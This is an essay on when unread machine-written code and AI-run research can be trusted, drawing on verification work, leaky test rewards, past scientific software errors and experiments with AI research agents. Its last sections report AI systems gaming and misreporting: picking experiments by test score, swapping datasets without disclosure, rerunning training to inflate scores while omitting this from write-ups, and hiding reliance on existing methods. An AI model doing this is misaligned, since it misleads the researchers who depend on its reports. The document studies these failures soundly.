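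Decades earlier, the computing pioneer Edsger Dijkstra had attacked the idea of instructing machines in ordinary language in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*. He considered formal notation a privilege, though others found it a burden and hoped a cleverer machine would relieve them of it. A few simple rules for manipulating symbols, he argued, exclude all sorts of nonsense that is nearly impossible to avoid in prose. He also argued that Greek mathematics stalled because it remained verbal and pictorial, and that symbols now let schoolchildren do what once took genius. In his view, the "naturalness" of ordinary language is mostly the ease of making statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious."

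Dijkstra also suspected that machines programmed in ordinary language would be as hard to build as to use. He guessed that people starting from ordinary language alone might need a few thousand years to arrive at a usable formal interface. Companies have since built machines that take instructions in English, and millions of people find them easy to use. His argument about nonsense has held up better, because ease of use lets someone ask for a slope without noticing that they haven't said what to do with blanks. A model can sometimes reply with a clarifying question, but only if it detects that the request needs one.

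Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, offer the most direct answer to this problem. Djinnlang is a language in which people write only specifications. A language model then writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification, and Dafny, a program verifier, checks the proof. To ask for the largest number in a list, for example, a programmer writes that the list must hold at least one number, and that the result must be in the list and at least as large as everything in it. The specification doesn't explain how to find that number. The model must also prove that the specification is unambiguous. If q(x, o) means that the specification accepts output o for input x, then for every permitted input:

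q(x, o₁) and q(x, o₂) together imply o₁ = o₂

Another proof must show that at least one acceptable output exists. Once both proofs succeed, the model has no choice about what the program computes, and Henniger and colleagues argue that nobody needs to read the code. The botanist would have to specify how to treat blanks in Djinnlang, because if two treatments gave different slopes, the proof of unambiguity would fail.

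The method already works on small programs. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT 6 Astra each completed all 256 proof obligations for three programs: a Sudoku solver, a file compressor and an interpreter for a small programming language. Including one round of optimisation, GPT's versions took 33 minutes to produce and cost about $47, while Claude's took 21 hours and cost about $1,026. Claude's programs ran much faster, however. On the hardest Sudoku puzzles, its optimised solver took 0.13 seconds, compared with 47.8 seconds for GPT's.

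The specifications were about as long as the simple code they specified. They ran to 70, 81 and 166 lines, and GPT's first working versions ran to 76, 72 and 187, not counting proofs. So a researcher who wrote such a specification might save little reading. But the specification should be easier to get right. When Henniger and colleagues drafted one for Djinnlang's own translator, failed proofs exposed four mistakes in it.

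An unambiguous specification can still be wrong. The botanist could precisely but mistakenly specify that every row containing a blank should be removed. Djinnlang also leaves running time to the model, so verified code could leak a secret key through its timing. A bug in the verifier could also let bad code through. Compilers share these last two limits. The larger difficulty for science is that many research requests, such as "see whether anything interesting is in this data", have no single right output to specify.

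### Errors that pass the tests

Developers train many coding models by having them write programs, testing each program, and adjusting the model to make programs that pass more likely. This training also rewards wrong programs that pass the tests. Zhang's 2026 study of this problem cites an audit of two public collections of training tasks, in which 25–28.5% of the tasks examined accepted at least one wrong solution.

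Compiler developers write each translation step to follow a rule about what code means, then use tests to find and remove mistakes. The bugs left in a released compiler are ones its tests missed, but passing the tests doesn't make a mistake more common. Training a language model against tests could reinforce mistakes that pass them, and the model's remaining errors might then be concentrated where the tests are weakest.

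Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested whether this happens with the ordinary flaws of a real test suite. Zhang trained a small model on 250 short Python tasks. One group of runs got its rewards from the original tests, about three per task, and the other from a stricter set of about 105 per task. Everything else was the same.

The weak tests rewarded 2,821 programs that failed the stricter ones. In 47.57% of these cases, the program was actually wrong and didn't just fail because of a quirk in the stricter tests. But the share of undeserved rewards did not grow over 400 training steps, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. On new tasks, the runs with strict tests finished only 0.20 percentage points ahead. Two other small models gave broadly similar results. Training seems to have rewarded errors the models already made, without teaching them to look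 for gaps in the tests.

That is only partly reassuring, because the models were tiny by current standards, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 400 steps is a short run. Planted flaws can do much more damage. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested a checker that accepted wrong answers if they were close enough to the right number. Training moved the models' wrong answers into that range until the checker accepted nearly all of them. Halving the range and putting it all on one side of the right answer made the checker accept fewer errors at the start, but the models ended up worse. A checker's error rate before training therefore doesn't show how reliable it will remain during training.

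*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of this research, draws a similar distinction. Random checking errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger can make progress stall or collapse. In one result it reports, a checker without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% from a stronger one. So a check that worked well last year may be much less reliable on a new model's output, even if the new model makes fewer mistakes overall. Researchers have also measured deliberate cheating by agents, which makes the problem worse.

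### How errors accumulate

A compiler's stages can follow one another safely because each one preserves meaning. Steps that are only probably right become less trustworthy as they add up. If each of n steps is right with probability p, every step is needed, and the errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is pⁿ. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a formal statement and proof. The decline is steep:

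| Chance that each step is right | All of 10 steps right | All of 100 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 5.6% | practically 0% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% |

The top row uses Kearns and Roth's rough estimate that three-quarters of AI proofs are correct. At that rate, a theory built on ten such proofs would almost certainly depend on at least one incorrect proof.

By the same formula, a small improvement in accuracy per step lets a model complete much longer tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges it to give the number of steps a model can complete with probability s, which is about ln(s)/ln(p), where p is the accuracy per step. A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps, and at 99.9% this rises to about 693.

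Steps are independent if an error in one makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. A language model's steps often aren't. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) notes that a model that misreads a constraint early on tends to get everything that depends on it wrong. If all ten steps rested on one reading of the request, and that reading was right three times in four, then all ten would be right 75% of the time, compared with 5.6% if the steps were independent. The figure can also fall below 5.6% if different attempts tend to go wrong at different steps. Multiplying the average accuracies therefore gives only a rough estimate. The exact calculation multiplies each step's chance of being right given that all the earlier ones were.

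A model's accuracy may also change during a task. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word at a time and asked for a running total. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns even the best in that experiment had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. This was partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. The researchers confirmed this effect by planting errors in the record of earlier turns. "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer, mostly didn't have this problem. One version of GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

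Longer tasks show the opposite trend. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that agents' results on research-engineering tasks fitted a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human. He withdrew that hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis showed the risk falling as a task went on. Under a constant risk, an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would complete a ten-hour task 0.1% of the time and a six-minute task 93% of the time. With the decline that Ord now thinks typical of agents, the figures would be about 6% and 84%. Ord also warns that nobody knows how long a task agents can complete with 99% reliability, because curves that fit the data about equally well give answers that differ twentyfold.

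The formula also assumes that nobody corrects errors. Suppose each of the ten steps is right 75% of the time, and a check after each step catches half of the errors, which someone then corrects. The chance that all ten are right rises from 5.6% to 26%. If the check catches 99% of errors, the chance rises to 98%. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that split a task of over a million steps into the smallest possible pieces and completed it without a mistake. An unaided agent that made one independent error in 10,000 steps would have had essentially no chance of doing this. Few research projects divide into such small and uniform pieces, but the result shows that long chains of model output don't have to fail.

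### When reading pays

Whether someone should read a particular piece of machine-generated detail depends on what else would catch its errors. A simple rule is to read when

p(1 − t)dL > c

where

- p is now the chance that the detail contains a serious error
- t is the chance that some other check catches the error
- d is the chance that a reader catches it if the other checks have not
- L is the loss if the error gets through
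- c is the cost of reading

The left side is the expected loss that reading prevents. Suppose, for illustration, that p is 0.25, d is 0.6, an undetected error would waste 100 hours of work, and reading takes 3 hours. If the other checks catch half of the errors, reading saves 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 100 = 7.5 hours on average, which is well worth the 3 hours it takes. If they catch 99%, reading saves only 0.15 hours, or nine minutes, and the researcher's time is better spent on something else. The two sides are equal when the checks catch 80%.

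Reading compiled code takes far more time than it saves. The newest LLVM compiler in the Csmith tests mistranslated about two random programs in a million. Using that rate as p, with no other check and the same values for d and L, reading the assembly would save less than half a second. But three hours spent reading AI-written work would be worthwhile, even with checks that catch 99% of errors, if a mistake could waste more than 2,000 hours. Other scientists who build on the result may lose much of that time, so a researcher who counts only their own wasted time will read too little.

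Böckeler recommends weighing much the same things: the impact of a failure, its probability, and how likely someone is to detect it. She still reads code when the impact is high and detection is unlikely. Under the formula, however, the value of reading depends on why detection is unlikely. Reading is more valuable when tests are weak, but less valuable when readers can't see the errors. If d were 0.2 in the example with t = 0.5, reading would save only 2.5 hours and would no longer be worth the time.

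d may be low for AI-written code. Diomidis Spinellis, a software engineering researcher, argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that models write code that looks plausible even when it is faulty. A reviewer can often catch a colleague's slip by thinking about the problem differently, but may believe they have understood plausible code and so accept a mistake in it. Chacón Sartori (2025), in *Architectures of Error*, likewise argues that human errors come from limits of memory, attention and reasoning, and model errors from statistical patterns in training data, so the two need different checks. Both arguments concern the causes of errors, and measuring d requires experiments on people who review such code.

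The value of t is no easier to know. A researcher could estimate it by planting known errors in a copy of the work and counting how many the checks catch, as long as the planted errors resemble the ones that models make. The researcher might also find that improving the checks is a better use of the three hours than reading. In the example where the checks catch half of the errors, improving them until they caught 90% would save 10 hours on average, compared with 7.5 from reading. The researcher could also rerun the improved checks with little extra work whenever the agent rewrote the code, whereas a reader would have to start over.

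## Unread software in science before language models

Long before language models wrote code, scientists relied on code they had not read. They ran a colleague's script or a standard package, or pasted results into a spreadsheet, and published the output. Other researchers later tested some of this software, so there is evidence of how it went wrong and how the errors were found, which was seldom by reading the code.

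### A script that depended on the order of files

In the summer of 2019, Yuheng Luo, a graduate student at the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa, checked some calculations about a compound from cyanobacteria and got different results than the group that first did them. Luo had used a Python script that chemists Patrick Willoughby, Matthew Jansma and Thomas Hoye published in 2014. According to Vice's *A Code Glitch May Have Caused Errors*, students then ran the script on several computers and found that the answer depended on the operating system.

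The script helps chemists identify a molecule by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which measures a number called the *chemical shift* for individual atoms. Chemists calculate the shifts that each candidate structure should produce and see which set fits the measurements. A molecule bends into several shapes, or *conformers*, and the shapes with lower energy are more common. The predicted shift δ of an atom is therefore a weighted average:

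δ = Σ wᵢδᵢ, where wᵢ = e^(−Eᵢ/RT) / Σ e^(−Eⱼ/RT)

Here Eᵢ is the energy of conformer i, δᵢ is the atom's shift in that conformer, T is the temperature and R is the gas constant. Each conformer has one file that gives its energy and another that gives its NMR data. The original script, Willoughby's *nmr-data_compilation.py* (2013), combined them as follows:

1. Ask Python's `glob` function for the names of all the output files in a folder.
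2. Put the energy files in one list and the NMR files in another, keeping the order that `glob` gave.
3. Calculate each conformer's weight from the list of energies.
4. Give the first weight to the first NMR file, the second weight to the second file, and so on.
5. Multiply each shift by its weight and add up the results.

Step 4 works only if both lists have the conformers in the same order. But `glob` returns names in the order the operating system supplies, which is alphabetical on some systems but not others. Suppose two conformers differ in energy by 1 kilocalorie per mole, and an atom has a shift of 170 in the lower-energy one and 176 in the other. At the script's temperature of 298 kelvin, about 84% of the molecules are in the lower-energy conformer, so the correct average is 170.9. If the script pairs the files wrongly, it gives 175.1, which looks just as plausible.

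The error in Hawaiʻi was smaller. Computing's *Programming error in a particular set of Python scripts* gives the results as 173.2 on Windows 10 and an older version of macOS, 172.7 on a newer macOS, and 172.4 on Ubuntu Linux. Only 173.2 was correct. A difference of less than one part per million could matter because the group, according to Chemistry World, was trying to distinguish structures with very similar NMR signals.

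The script read each conformer's number from the file name but never used the numbers to match the files. The corrected version, Willoughby, Luo and Sun's *nmr-data_compilation.py* (2019), sorts the names and stops if the numbers in the two lists disagree. A reader of the original could have found the fault, but only by knowing that `glob` doesn't guarantee any order. According to a thread on Python's discussion forum, also titled *A Code Glitch May Have Caused Errors*, Python's documentation was somewhat ambiguous about this until 2016, and the script's developers saw nothing wrong because they had tested it on a system that sorts the names. Developers debated on Python's bug tracker (2019) whether `glob` should always sort, which would have prevented the error.

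By then 158 studies had cited the 2014 paper. Some never used the script, and the rest rarely named the operating system, so nobody can tell from the publications how many were wrong. The journal published an *Addendum* (2020) to the paper the following July.

A similar error had earlier led Geoffrey Chang's laboratory at the Scripps Research Institute to retract five papers, as Greg Miller reported in *A Scientist's Nightmare* (*Science*, 2006). The laboratory had used a program that swapped two columns of data, which inverted the map it used to work out protein structures. Chang found the error after another laboratory published a conflicting structure for a related protein.

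### Genes that became dates

Excel turns the gene symbol *SEPT2* into 2-Sep and *MARCH1* into 1-Mar without warning. Researchers described the problem in 2004. In *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (2016), Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta measured how common it was. They used a program to scan 35,175 Excel files that accompanied papers in 18 journals, looking for gene lists with entries that resembled dates or numbers. They then opened every flagged file by hand. Of the 3,597 papers with gene lists, 704 (19.6%) had errors. In 166 files, nothing else in the row identified the gene, so a reader could not recover the right name. Some files had errors in their first few lines, which suggests that nobody had looked at them properly before publication.

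That finding got a lot of attention, so Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues expected the errors to become rarer. For *Gene name errors* (2021), they screened 166,139 genomics articles from 2014 to 2020 and found errors in 3,436 of the 11,117 that had gene lists in Excel, or 30.9%. This is higher than the earlier figure partly because they searched a wider range of journals, and partly because their program also recognised the five-digit numbers Excel uses to store dates. The rate barely changed, from 30.1% in 2014 to 31.4% in 2020. It was 44.1% in *Nature*, probably because papers there come with more and longer lists. *Gene Updater* reports a much smaller check of files from June 2022, which found date errors in 28 of 81.

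Users could not learn which spreadsheet programs were safe. In 2016 Google Sheets left gene names alone and LibreOffice converted them to dates, but by 2021 the reverse was true. The committee that names human genes eventually changed names to suit the software, and *SEPT1* became *SEPTIN1*.

Anyone can find these errors in seconds by sorting the column, which brings the dates to the top. Sorting is quicker and more reliable than reading thousands of rows, but it only helps if someone does it, and evidently many authors, reviewers and editors didn't.

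The errors may not have changed many conclusions. Abeysooriya and colleagues acknowledge that argument but consider the dates a symptom of a larger problem, that spreadsheets make mistakes hard to notice. They recommend scripts in Python or R, which don't convert gene names to dates. An agent that writes such a script would avoid this particular mistake.

### Brain scans of people at rest

The errors in brain-imaging software were harder to see because the software worked as its designers intended. A functional MRI (fMRI) scanner records activity in many small cubes of the brain, called voxels. Researchers often look for clusters of active voxels. The software first marks every voxel whose signal passes a threshold, then tests whether any cluster of marked voxels is larger than chance would produce. This test requires a model of how large clusters get when there is no real effect.

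Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, tested SPM, FSL and AFNI, three common packages for analysing brain scans. They took scans of 499 healthy people at rest, invented timings for a task that nobody had performed, and analysed random groups of them. Any activity that the software linked to the task was therefore a false positive. They ran 3 million such analyses. Only 5% should have had a false positive anywhere in the brain, but the rate was as high as 70% for some combinations of settings.

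Thomas Nichols, one of the three, explains in NISOx's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016) that a threshold of p = 0.01 gave false-alarm rates of 50% or more. With p = 0.001 the rates were much lower, though almost always above 5%. Testing each voxel separately was safe but often too cautious. A permutation test, which reshuffles the data to see what chance produces and so needs fewer assumptions, mostly gave rates close to 5%.

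*Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2015), an earlier version of the study, identified the likely cause. Nearby voxels tend to have similar signals, and the packages assumed that this similarity fades with distance along a bell-shaped curve. In real scans it fades more slowly, so chance produces larger patches than the software allowed for. The similarity matters most for large patches, which would explain why the lower threshold performed so badly.

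Checking the code against this statistical theory would not have revealed the error, because the code matched the theory. Comparing the packages with one another might not have helped either, because separate groups had built them on much the same assumption. Eklund and colleagues could expose the error because they had data for which they knew the right answer. Such data had been too expensive to collect for this purpose, and the test became possible only when laboratories began sharing their scans.

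The three researchers first wrote that their results questioned "the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies", in a summary that Gelman (2016) reprinted in *fMRI clusterf*. This was roughly the size of the whole fMRI literature. Nichols regretted the number and worked out a better one from surveys of published papers. About 80% of the papers contained original data, 59% of those corrected for making many comparisons, 79% of those used clusters, and 24% of those used a threshold of 0.01 or looser:

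40,000 × 0.80 × 0.59 × 0.79 × 0.24 ≈ 3,600

The journal first declined to publish a correction but later agreed, and the sentence now refers to "a number of fMRI studies". Even the 3,600 papers are not all wrong, because a strong effect would survive a better test. Nichols also estimated that about 13,000 papers used no correction for multiple comparisons.

Specialists in the method replied in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* that it fails "when, and only when", the threshold is low, and that this was already well known. Specialists may have known it, but many users either didn't know or didn't act on it. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* examined 388 later studies, of which 270 used clusters. Of these, 121 set a looser threshold than 0.001 and another 21 didn't report one. Most users of FSL kept its default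 of 0.01, so a setting that many of them probably never thought about affected their results.

### Physics programs that agreed

Density functional theory is a method for calculating the properties of materials from quantum physics, and many groups have written programs for it. *Reproducibility in density functional theory calculations of solids* (Lejaeghere et al., 2016) compared 15 of these programs on the same problem, calculating how the energy of 71 crystals, each made of one element, changes with volume. The calculations used 40 different ways of representing the atoms and electrons. For each pair of methods, a single number, Δ, summarised the gap between the two energy curves.

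Bowler explains in *Testing the reproducibility of DFT calculations* that the recent programs typically differed by less than a thousandth of an electronvolt per atom, about as little as high-precision experiments differ from one another. Older methods agreed less closely. Bosoni, Beal and colleagues (2023) note in *How to verify the precision of density-functional-theory implementations* that the mainstream programs had not agreed so well a decade earlier. Users therefore had much better reason to rely on the programs in 2016 than in 2006, whether or not they had read any of the code.

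This field had advantages that the brain-imaging researchers lacked. A formula defined what every program had to compute, several teams had written programs independently, and anyone could compare the numerical outputs. Bosoni and colleagues extended the test to 960 crystals, ten for each element from hydrogen to curium. Most of these crystals would not be stable in nature, but a correct program should still give the right energy for them. The team took reference values from two of the most precise programs and used them to check nine faster approaches, some of which it then improved.

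But all the programs in 2016 used the same approximation, known as PBE, so their agreement can't show that PBE describes real materials correctly. *Reproducibility of Hybrid Density Functional Calculations for Equation-of-State Properties and Band Gaps* (2022) warns against assuming similar agreement for hybrid approximations, which programs implement in quite different ways. In *Reproducibility of density functional approximations* (2023), Lehtola and Marques found incorrect formulas for many recently published approximations. They help develop a shared library of these formulas, and say that reliable reference values for checking new ones are often missing.

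Users' choices can also make results disagree. *Reproducibility of high-throughput density-functional-theory calculations* (Lu, Li and Reimers, 2025) shows that automated calculations of the band gap, an important property, differ with the workflow. The result depends, for instance, on whether the same procedure was used to determine the atoms' positions and to calculate the band gap. A good program therefore doesn't guarantee a reproducible result, and an agent could choose these settings badly while running software that passes every test.

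### Depending on other people's knowledge

Philosophers have asked what entitles someone to believe a result when they haven't checked the work behind it. John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) discusses a 99-author physics paper on the lifetime of certain subatomic particles. No single author could have done all the work or vouched for every part of it. Hardwig concluded that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the knowledge belongs to the group.

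On this account, a person can rationally believe a claim because they have good reason to think that someone else has good reason to believe it. In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig added that such trust depends on the other person's honesty and competence, including their sense of the limits of that competence. Chemists who used the NMR script had good reason to trust its makers, but the makers had not tested whether the files would line up on every computer, so they had no good reason to think they would.

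If an agent writes a script and nobody reads it, there may be nobody who can vouch for it. The agent can print a justification for each step, but that only adds unread detail unless someone checks it. Anyone relying on the script therefore needs another reason to trust it, such as evidence of how often similar scripts are right.

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), Paul Humphreys calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person doesn't then know all of its relevant elements. It is *essentially* opaque if no human could ever know them all, as with a simulation that has billions of steps. The NMR script was opaque only to people who hadn't studied it. The same is true of most scripts that agents write, even if no one can understand the inner workings of the language model.

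People may also misjudge which details are relevant. Philip Williams, who led the group in Hawaiʻi, told Vice that researchers don't usually report their operating system because it shouldn't matter. He added that people tend to assume that "a computer program always spits out the correct answer".

### When an opaque process deserves trust

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued in *Grounds for Trust* (2018) that people can be justified in believing the output of an opaque process. They built on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually leads to true beliefs. In their version, *computational reliabilism*, someone is justified in believing the result of a simulation if the simulation is reliable, whether or not they can follow its steps. They list four sources of evidence that it is:

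- **Verification and validation.** Verification asks whether a program solves its equations correctly, and validation asks whether the results match the world. The comparison of physics programs was verification, while the resting brain scans tested a statistical model against real data.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers change the model or its assumptions and see whether the result survives. Running the NMR script on a second computer was a crude relative of this.
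- **A history of successes and failures.** Methods that have worked in the past deserve more trust.
- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists judge how to build the simulation and whether its results make sense.

A long track record is good evidence that software works only to the extent that people would have noticed its failures. In the brain-imaging case, the field was 25 years old and had produced tens of thousands of papers, but those years of use had not tested the software very well, because a false patch of activity looks much like a real one. People who use a compiler are more likely to notice when something goes wrong, because their programs crash or give absurd answers.

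A well-known objection to reliabilism also applies here. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pointed out in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998) that any belief comes from many processes at once, some broader than others, and that the theory doesn't settle which one has to be reliable. The NMR script was reliable on Windows 10 but not on Ubuntu, and cluster analysis did fairly well at one threshold and badly at another. An agent might write correct scripts 95% of the time and still mishandle most files with blank cells, which would make the 95% a poor guide for the botanist. Measuring reliability on files more like the botanist's would help, but narrower categories have fewer cases with known answers.

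In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Durán and Karin Jongsma applied the theory to medical AI and argued that a reliable system gives doctors a reason to believe its output but doesn't by itself justify acting on it. Similarly, a program's reliability may not be enough to justify publishing its results.

In *Beyond Transparency* (2025), Durán extended the theory to machine learning and other algorithms. In the extended theory, their reliability depends on how people specify, code, use and maintain them. A language model with many users and published test results might do reasonably well by this standard, though companies replace their models often. A script the model writes for one analysis has no such history, so most of the evidence for trusting it would have to come from tests of the script itself.

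The botanist could imitate the resting-scan test by making up a file of plant heights with a known slope and leaving some of the notes blank. The heights should not lie exactly on a straight line, because the script could then discard rows and still give the right answer. With heights of 1, 2, 3 and 8 on days 1 to 4, the correct slope is 2.2, but if only day 4 has no note, the script drops that day and prints 1.

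## Experiments on AI-run research and AI-written code

The botanist's made-up file is useful because the botanist knows the right slope before running the script. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, applied the same idea to systems that carry out research from the hypothesis to the finished paper. They invented a research task, controlled every part of it, and looked for bad scientific practice in the systems' work. They also measured how much of that bad practice an auditor could detect from the paper alone, so the study is close to a direct test of whether the detail behind a paper can go unread.

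### A research task that nobody had seen

The system's task is to train a program that classifies strings of coloured shapes by whether they obey a hidden rule. A rule combines several conditions, for example that a string has exactly three triangles and that its fourth shape is red. The task had to be new because a language model may reproduce the answers to a well-known problem from its training data.

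Luo and colleagues tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both are old by now. The AI Scientist v2 normally wrote its code with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic was already retiring in August 2025, so the researchers substituted OpenAI's o3-mini. They looked for four faults:

- choosing easy datasets that make a method look good
- letting test data leak into training
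- reporting whichever measure of success is most flattering
- running many experiments and reporting the one that did best on the test data

Both systems had the last fault, and The AI Scientist v2 also favoured easy datasets. Neither leaked test data or picked flattering measures, but the experiments revealed some other faults that the researchers were not looking for.

The researchers had each system pick four datasets from a list of 20 with random letters for names. They also showed it the best score that anyone had supposedly achieved on each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones. The AI Scientist v2 picked 47.1% of its datasets from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18.0% when it saw no scores. Agent Laboratory's choices did not depend on difficulty. In 82.4% of the runs where it made a choice, it picked the first four datasets on the list, although the researchers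 had shuffled the list each time.

To test for leakage, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the labels at random, so a method without leakage could hardly score above 80% or 70% on the test data. The AI Scientist v2 reported between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs. It had replaced the data with a smaller sample or with data it generated itself, rather than using the test answers, and the finished paper sometimes didn't mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs and disclosed it in neither paper. It gave faster training or prototyping as the reason in its log. Much as with the botanist's missing rows, a step taken for convenience changed the result, and the paper looked normal.

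The test for flattering measures needed two measures that were equally good, so that a system would have no honest reason to prefer one. Luo and colleagues invented a pair of the form

weighted accuracy = Σ cᵢrᵢ / Σ cᵢ

where rᵢ is 1 if the program classified string i correctly and 0 otherwise. In one measure cᵢ is the number of different shapes in the string, and in the other it is the number of different colours. The researchers then mislabelled some of the most varied strings in the test data, which pulled one measure below the other. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs where the instructions listed it first, whether or not it was the higher of the two. The AI Scientist v2 usually reported both, but in 16 of its 40 runs it reported neither and used some other measure instead. This isn't cheating, but a reader of the paper would probably assume that somebody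 had a reason for the choice.

### Picking the winner on the test data

Researchers in machine learning set test data aside and use it once, at the end, because choosing among methods by their test scores makes the chosen method look better than it is. Suppose 20 methods answer 100 yes-or-no questions at random. Each will score about 50%, give or take 5 points, but the best of the 20 will score about 59% on average. A paper that reports only that method will appear to show that it does better than guessing.

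Both systems run many experiments and use a language model to decide which is most promising. Luo and colleagues collected sets of five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They reversed the test scores so the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. A system that ignored test scores would keep choosing the same experiment.

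| Share of choices | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original | The AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The reversed sets are artificial, since good methods rarely do so badly on test data. In real projects the effect on the final score would usually be smaller, but it would be hard to notice from the paper, which describes only the chosen experiment.

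### What an auditor can find

Luo and colleagues then gave research projects from the two systems to an AI auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions for detecting each fault. For each fault, they used 200 projects, half of which had it, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The auditor saw either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

| Fault | Accuracy with paper alone | Accuracy with paper, logs and code |
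|---|---|---|
| Easy datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Leaked test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Flattering measures | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With the paper alone, the auditor flagged 47% of the faulty projects and 44% of the sound ones, so its warnings were nearly useless. With the logs and code, it flagged 78% of the faulty projects, but also 30% of the sound ones. If a quarter of all projects were faulty, fewer than half of its warnings would be correct.

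These figures may somewhat overstate how well the auditor detects faults. Leaked test data and misused measures were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers added them to existing projects by hand and altered the logs to match. The auditor also knew which fault to look for. However, a current model would probably do better than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The result is strong evidence against judging AI-run research by the paper alone, but it doesn't show that a person has to read the rest, because the auditor that did better was a language model. That auditor caught close to 80% of errors, the level at which reading stopped being worthwhile in the earlier example. Luo and colleagues did not test people on the same projects, so their study doesn't show whether a human reader would have caught the remaining faults.

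The later paper *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion. It compared the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated tool for reviewing papers, with a form of review that also covered a project's other files. It found that the tool "cannot be trusted in isolation" and that the fuller review revealed three kinds of failure.

### Write-ups that oversell

Newer models are much more capable, but their reports of their own work can still be misleading. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a way of training language models that would match a recent human invention. That invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had access to the internet. Each had 3,000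 hours of graphics processor time for its experiments.

Fable's method brought no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time and excluded gains that didn't count, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from older methods Sol already had access to.

Both models reported better results than this. Each had repeated nearly identical training runs, and a repeat would sometimes score higher by chance alone, like the best of the 20 worthless methods. Their transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model being trained). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's didn't mention them.

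Owen and Bye think the reruns were probably *reward hacking*, which means raising a score in a way that defeats its purpose. They can't tell how far intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour caused the reruns, but the cause hardly matters to someone who relies on the result.

The write-ups also described the new methods at length without mentioning that the methods did little or borrowed from existing work. Owen and Bye said the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", so this kind of fault is hard to catch by checking statements one at a time. The useful evidence came from the transcripts and from comparisons with other runs. Owen and Bye concluded that a person would have to check all of the models' research carefully, and that this makes the models less useful for research.

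Two newer models, released while the study was under way, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by building on a partial version of SDPO. It had searched the provided code for "SDPO", but its write-up never mentioned the method. Claude Fable 5.1 tried SDPO but gave up after several bad results, and the change it claimed as its main novelty contributed little to its score. Neither matched the original SDPO. A reader who knew the field might have recognised Astra's idea from the code, but the write-up gave less reason to suspect that it wasn't new.

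### Bad papers with honest logs

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found almost the opposite pattern. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions from two unpublished papers, some of whose authors also worked on the study. One question was about the "personas" that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it has received before. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, and separate credits for experiments. The people who had worked on each original paper then graded the agent's version as if reviewing it for a leading conference.

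Reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including repairing rented machines that kept crashing. But they abandoned good ideas after small, unconvincing experiments, then wrote up the failures as findings. One agent tried a few signals for detecting unfamiliar data and concluded that no such signal existed. The paper's reviewer called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

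Kirgis and colleagues read the raw record of the model's calls and all the code the agents had saved, and found no significant reward hacking, by which they meant hiding or misrepresenting experiments or data to support a more compelling conclusion. The agents tended to start with attractive claims and withdraw them when the evidence contradicted them. When one result suddenly seemed to reverse a negative finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Five times, a subordinate agent invented or misreported a result, and the agent in charge caught it each time. The researchers had specifically told it to double-check its subordinates' work.

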